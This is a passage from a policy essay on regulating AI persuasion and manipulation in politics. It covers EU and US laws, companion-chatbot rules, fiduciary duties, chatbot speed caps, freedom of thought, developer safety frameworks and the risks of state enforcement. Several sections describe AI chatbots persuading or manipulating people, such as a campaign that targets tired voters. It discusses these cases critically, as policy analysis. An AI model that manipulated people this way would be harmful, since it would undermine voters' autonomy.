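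The regulation passes the test easily, since it treats the tram's supporters and opponents alike. But Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their services in the EU, saying the rules were unworkable, so a neutral rule removed a good deal of lawful speech. This may not have affected everyone equally, since a large party with a famous leader can probably manage without such advertisements, while a new party may have relied on them because they were cheap.

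American states have concentrated on fakes. Littau (2026) reports more than eighty state bills on AI and political falsehood since 2019, at least twenty of which have become law. Michigan requires a label, while Texas makes it a crime to distribute a deepfake video in the thirty days before an election. Deepfakes are open to a complaint that doesn't depend on falsehood, so these laws don't necessarily fail the test, even though the usual complaint is that voters will believe something false. A fake recording of a councillor taking a bribe is fabricated evidence even if she did take one, just as a knife planted by a police officer is fabricated evidence even if the suspect is guilty.

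The argument from fabricated evidence covers only fakes that people would mistake for real recordings, so it can't justify a law that also covers obvious parodies. Mchangama, who runs a free-speech think tank, objected in 2024 that two new California laws would ban such parodies. A federal judge ruled against both laws in August 2025, one of them on free speech grounds.

Labels are a milder remedy, which the EU will require in addition to the ban in Article 5. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the ban is much narrower than the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. But labels cannot be justified as a defence against persuasion. Those that Gallegos and colleagues tested did not make messages less persuasive, even though nearly 95% of the people who saw one believed it.

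Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, gives a different reason for labels. She argues that they could improve people's knowledge of the content around them and help them respect individual expression, and she wants public platforms to enforce a duty to label. The null result weakens this argument less, since people can be entitled to know whether a person wrote something even if knowing doesn't change their minds.

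States have also begun to regulate companion chatbots, which present themselves as friends or partners. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a person, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar reminder, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are minors. The reminder appears whatever the conversation is about, so it passes the test.

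Both laws also require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and California's procedure must stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide. That requirement fails the test because it rests on the view that suicide is a bad thing to be persuaded of, though few people would drop it for that reason. Sewell Setzer, whose death led to the *Garcia* case, was fourteen, and Scanlon's 1972 theory already made exceptions for children and for people whose capacity to weigh reasons is impaired. The requirement is harder to justify for a healthy adult who wants to discuss assisted dying. An earlier draft of the Californian bill would also have required operators to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. That rule was more purely about method, but legislators removed it before the bill passed.

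### Fraud, loyalty and Norton's proposals

Fraud law restricted a method of persuasion long before computers existed. A seller commits fraud by telling a buyer a material lie, intending the buyer to rely on it. A seller who lies about a good horse has still lied, so the rule passes the test. Richard Sherwin, a law professor writing in the Taipei Times, compares hidden corporate manipulation for profit to fraud and argues that neither deserves free speech protection. He thinks counterspeech cannot work as it usually does when people don't notice the influence they need to answer. But fraud is relatively easy to judge because a court can check whether the seller's statement was true. Sherwin's comparison leaves this out, and the midnight message contains no lie for a court to find.

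A person can breach a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of loyalty to someone who depends on them, without lying. A solicitor who gives accurate advice but conceals that she profits from it has broken her duty. The duty depends on the relationship, and the US Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). It held that a man whose registration as an investment adviser had been revoked could keep publishing newsletters, because they gave every subscriber the same general advice, regardless of individual circumstances. A chatbot that has information about a user's savings and answers their questions seems more like a personal adviser than a newsletter.

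Jack Balkin has proposed treating some companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries" with duties of this kind. The idea fits an assistant that Maria has chosen to rely on, which would then have to tell her if an advertiser had paid for its advice. It doesn't fit the campaign's chatbot, because a campaign is an advocate for its candidate and nobody expects it to be loyal to the voters it is trying to persuade.

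Helen Norton's proposals aim at manipulation more directly, and she designed them to survive a First Amendment challenge. One approach is to treat some practices as conduct rather than speech. Collecting data, or using an algorithm to exploit it, arguably affects people without communicating anything to them. A rule against using Maria's phone data to detect when she is tired would regulate the campaign's conduct without restricting its argument. *The Problem of Online Manipulation* mentions a study in which researchers altered the emotional content of hundreds of thousands of Facebook users' feeds. That might count as conduct too, although the researchers did it by choosing which posts people saw.

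Norton also considers what follows if courts treat a manipulative practice as speech. The government would then have to justify its rules by the distinct harm she thinks manipulation does. Her argument is most convincing for advertising. American courts protect advertisements largely because they inform buyers, and for that reason they already allow governments to ban misleading ones. An advertisement designed to stop buyers from thinking serves them no better than a misleading one. The same reasoning faces much stronger objections in elections, because the officials who decide what counts as manipulation may be candidates themselves.

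### A speed limit for chatbots

A legislature that wanted to avoid the word "manipulation" could instead limit the length and speed of chatbots' replies. In the contest with elite debaters, the AI models lost their lead when the researchers held them to about 55 words a reply and made them wait 92 seconds. A law could impose the same limits on any chatbot that argues about politics. Nobody would have to decide which arguments are good, and an inspector could check compliance by counting words and timing replies.

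The cap would make useful explanations much slower. At that pace, a 1,000-word explanation of a ballot proposal would take eighteen or nineteen replies and about 28 minutes. Chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories also work by giving evidence, and the cap would slow them just as much. People who are learning a language or use a screen reader may need longer explanations, and the cap would be hardest on anyone with a complicated question. It would also have to cover either all conversation with chatbots, which would be absurd, or only persuasive conversation about politics, in which case officials would still have to decide what counts as persuasion.

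The benefit is less certain than the experiment suggests, because nobody trained those models to be persuasive within the limits. A model limited to twelve claims could learn to choose the best twelve, and a slow chatbot can still talk to a million people at once. American courts would probably object too. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending partly because they reduced the quantity of political speech. It called the idea of restricting some people's speech to enhance the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

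A limit that the listener sets avoids much of this. Maria could tell her phone to accept no political messages after ten at night, or no more than five claims at a time, and the law could require campaigns to comply. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a similar law, which let householders order a sender of unwanted advertisements to stop writing to them. *Respecting Listeners’ Autonomy*, by the legal scholar Ashutosh Bhagwat, studies when the state may enforce a listener's wish to be left alone. Under such a law, the state carries out Maria's decision instead of making one for her, and her neighbours can still receive everything. But the people who most need a limit may never set one, especially if they enjoy the conversation.

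### Freedom of thought as a listener's claim

Some lawyers want to base such protections on a right held by the listener. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought separately from freedom of expression, and lets governments restrict expression in some circumstances but never thought. The Conversation's *Freedom of thought is being threatened* calls freedom of thought a "forgotten freedom" and argues that companies and politicians now threaten it by exploiting biases instead of appealing to reason. Farahany (2023) defends a broader right to "cognitive liberty", which includes freedom from unwanted interference with one's thinking and freedom to use technologies that change one's own brain.

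If Maria has a right not to have her thinking interfered with, a rule against manipulation protects her freedom against the campaign's, and a court has to consider both claims. Without that right, the rule is only an exception to the campaign's freedom.

The right to freedom of thought is absolute, which is a difficulty as well as an attraction. It can't be balanced against other interests, so if every persuasive message interfered with thought, all of them would be unlawful. Defenders therefore have to say which influences count as interference, which returns them to the disputed definition of manipulation. The right was also meant mainly to stop governments from punishing people for their beliefs or forcing them to reveal them. Cheong quotes a US Supreme Court justice who wrote in 1942 that even the most tyrannical government cannot control "the inward workings of the mind". If that were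 true, nobody would need the right, which may be partly why courts have made so little practical use of it.

Interference would also be hard to prove, because Maria would need to show what she would have thought without the message, and neither she nor a court can observe that. An inquiry into her state of mind would also intrude on the mental privacy the case is meant to protect. Examining the campaign's process would be easier. Cheong takes this approach and regards the complete elimination of AI manipulation as unrealistic. She proposes review boards for AI systems, modelled on the ones that approve university experiments on people, and professional ethics rules for developers, like those for doctors and lawyers. Under such a system, the campaign would have to explain its plan to test messages on tired people before it ran the test. Requiring every pressure group to do that would be a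 kind of licensing, so the idea is better applied to large developers than to the people who use their models.

### What the AI companies restrict themselves

Developers have their own rules on persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023 as its policy on dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. Its highest level for persuasion was the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which is close to a general persuader. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. It said it would instead rely on its terms of use, which restricted political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate covert influence operations.

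OpenAI's revised framework reserved its tracked categories for capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and that met other conditions, including being measurable. This has some justification, since nothing in the experiments suggests that persuasion has caused harm on that scale. But a developer that stops testing for a capability is less likely to notice when a model acquires it.

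Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels at which the company must consider extra safeguards. The new level describes a model that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the expected result. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published two months earlier, also lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks that companies agree to assess. OpenAI signed that code, so it committed to assessing the risk a few months after removing it from its own framework.

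Both approaches have awkward results under the test. OpenAI's rule on campaigning treated all parties alike, but it restricted a subject rather than a method, so it applied equally to a campaign with a fair and accurate message and one that planned to frighten people. The tenants' group with £500 would have lost a cheap tool, while the developer could have paid someone to adapt an open model. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns what the model can do, which is closer to a rule about method, but the company must decide which harms count. Users have no vote on either policy and usually can't appeal to a court.

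### Huemer's case for suppressing only lies

In *When to Suppress Speech*, Huemer (2022) asks what speech a private company ought to suppress, leaving aside what the law should require. He rejects Mill's claim that silencing an opinion assumes infallibility, because it could make sense to suppress an idea that was very probably false and very harmful. He also accepts that counterspeech can fail, since it works only on people who are willing to listen and able to weigh arguments. People who invent stories can make them as entertaining as they like, while honest writers have to keep to what happened.

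Huemer still thinks that suppressing sincere opinions usually does more harm than good. He describes five costs.

- *Error.* People are unreliable about controversial questions, and those who have suppressed opinions in the past were usually wrong.
- *Entrenchment.* People whose views are suppressed keep them, stop hearing replies and lose trust in the institution that silenced them.
- *Intellectual corruption.* Those who can silence an opponent no longer need to answer, so even a correct ideology becomes lazier and more extreme.
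- *Penumbral suppression.* Cautious people avoid whole subjects because they cannot tell where the forbidden zone ends.
- *Damage to liberal order.* Discussion lets people with incompatible beliefs live together, and if it ends they may turn to violence.

Huemer argues that these drawbacks are much smaller for lies, meaning assertions the speaker does not believe. The inventor of the QAnon conspiracy theory, who posed as a senior official, had no sincere view for anyone to learn from. Huemer would therefore let platforms ban such posts, but not a sincere but mistaken argument that immigration harms the economy. He thinks platforms should assume a speaker is sincere when they cannot tell.

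This is a sensible rule for human speakers, but it fits AI persuaders badly. If a chatbot has no beliefs, it doesn't believe anything it asserts, so on Huemer's definition even its correct account of a bus timetable is a lie. The definition could refer to the beliefs of the chatbot's operator instead, but the operator may never have considered the sentence. Huemer also says that platforms should usually tolerate content that misleads by omitting crucial information, because there is too much of it and the boundary is too unclear. The one-sided dossier on tram projects is content of that kind, and his rule would permit most of what an optimising campaign does.

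His first cost also weighs less against rules about method. His examples of mistaken suppressors include the Church, which campaigned against the idea that the earth goes round the sun, and communist governments that banned criticism of communism. These authorities suppressed conclusions, whereas a rule against false identities can be enforced without judging whether a conclusion is true. Huemer is too confident that people rarely doubt their opponents' sincerity. He thinks Donald Trump was lying about fraud in the 2020 election, but many of Trump's supporters would say that Trump believed it. Even a rule confined to lies would lead to disputes over whose lies to suppress.

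### Why regulators may do worse

Even honest and careful officials would make many mistakes, because seriously objectionable manipulation may be rare among the messages they examine. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 messages are manipulative, and that officials correctly identify 90 of them and wrongly condemn only 5% of the rest. They will then condemn 495 legitimate messages, about 85% of all the messages they act against. Giving officials something easier to judge helps more than improving their judgement. For example, if they only have to decide whether a campaign used health data without consent, they can check for a consent form.

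A vague offence also silences people whom no official would have punished. A charity that expects to raise £10,000 from a lawful appeal has reason to cancel it if it sees a 1% risk of a £2 million fine, because the expected fine is £20,000. It might drop a moving photograph that was fair. Huemer points out that this effect grows with the vagueness of the rule, the size of the penalty and the caution of the speaker. The EU's ban combines a vague central term with very large fines, though its requirement of significant harm should reassure most charities. A regulator could reduce the fear by issuing warnings before fines and publishing examples of what it permits.

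Officials are not always honest and careful. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess "systemic risks". *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes how Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, publicly pressed platforms at the start of the war in Gaza to remove more disinformation and content related to Hamas. Civil society groups, and reportedly some of the Commission's own staff, feared that he was encouraging companies to suppress speech that was merely objectionable. He could do this because "risk" can mean many things. "Manipulation" is no more precise, and a minister who had just lost a referendum would be tempted to accuse the winning side of it.

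Private enforcement is also open to abuse. According to Techdirt, any registered voter can file a complaint under California's rules on AI political content. In Michigan the attorney general, an aggrieved candidate or a voters' organisation can do so, and every state law Techdirt reviewed lets complainants ask a court to stop the speech or perhaps require a label. A campaign can therefore take its opponent to court in the last week before a vote, when even a weak complaint uses up the opponent's time and money. If most campaigns use AI for some of their writing, most will have broken a labelling law somewhere, and complainants can choose which side to pursue. A narrow duty, such as labelling only fabricated recordings, gives them far fewer violations to choose from.

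FIRE objects to labels on principle. Its *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* argues that making people disclose their use of AI forces them to speak and so violates their control over their own expression. FIRE also opposed a 2024 proposal by the US communications regulator to require broadcasters to announce when a political advertisement contained AI-generated material. But American law already makes political advertisers say who paid, and the Supreme Court upheld such a requirement in *Citizens United* (2010), the same decision that freed corporate spending. A label saying how someone made a message may be harder to defend than one saying who paid, because voters learn nothing useful from being told that an AI tool removed background noise.

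*Automated Propaganda* (2025), by the philosophers Bartek Chomanski and Lode Lauwaert, argues that labelling laws would not improve political discussion even if governments enforced them fairly, because whether a bot wrote something is politically relevant information, and people reason very poorly about such information. A voter might dismiss a sound argument because a machine produced it, or decide that all of her opponents are machines. Chomanski and Lauwaert add that the threat of coordinated disinformation appears overstated. *The AI Election Panic* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2025) likewise says that AI-generated content had limited impact on recent elections, and opposes outright bans on political deepfakes.

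The experiments give the first point some support, since people who thought they were talking to a machine argued back less. The point counts against labels more than against other rules about method. The second point is a fair objection to emergency measures, but the elections in question took place before the models that beat champion debaters existed. A legislature could answer both points by paying for field experiments before it passed a ban.

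### Competition, and the state as persuader

FIRE would rather have more AI systems than more rules. Reason's *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?* (2025), written by leaders of FIRE and the Cosmos Institute, warns that a few dominant systems could hide dissent without banning it. In its example, the parents of a child with asthma never learn of a treatment that would help, because their AI search shows only approved ones. It favours transparency, competition between models and the freedom to take one's data elsewhere. The two organisations offered $1 million in grants for open-source projects and suggested an AI that challenges its user's assumptions, public debates between models and a permanent log of all of a model's answers.

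These tools don't require a censor, and the debate experiments suggest that a rival model can help people judge more accurately. But competition gives people what they choose, and many choose a companion that flatters them over one that points out flaws in their reasoning. Persuaders can also use open tools, since the training method tested in the 2025 experiments helped cheap open models most. And a debate between models won't help Maria if she hears only from the campaign's chatbot. Brown suggests measures between regulation and leaving the market alone. He thinks state control over which ranking a platform uses would risk abuse, and prefers antitrust law or public grants to support many forums with different rankings.

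The most serious objection to state regulation is that the state may have the strongest means of persuasion. Governments hold tax, health and school records on everyone, and they have long tried to steer people with "nudges", such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, fears that AI could turn this mild paternalism into "soft totalitarianism", because a system that frames every choice for everyone would leave people few chances to discover that it was wrong. He would build AI that asks people useful questions instead of steering them to an answer. Koralus also cites research that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, so the danger lies in what AI might add to nudging, not in existing nudges. A government that could manipulate citizens through its own chatbots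 while banning its critics from using the same methods would be worse than leaving persuasion unregulated.

That objection rules out any law on manipulation that exempts the government. It supports applying the same limits to ministries first, and making them publish every version of a message they test and send. Wu argues that the First Amendment should also apply when officials encourage private mobs or foreign powers to attack their critics, and the same reasoning would cover a ministry that paid a company to run its chatbots. An independent court or election authority would have to enforce these limits, but governments often appoint the people who run them. Even so, publishing the messages would at least let a ministry's opponents check whether it had told commuters one thing about the tram and taxpayers another.
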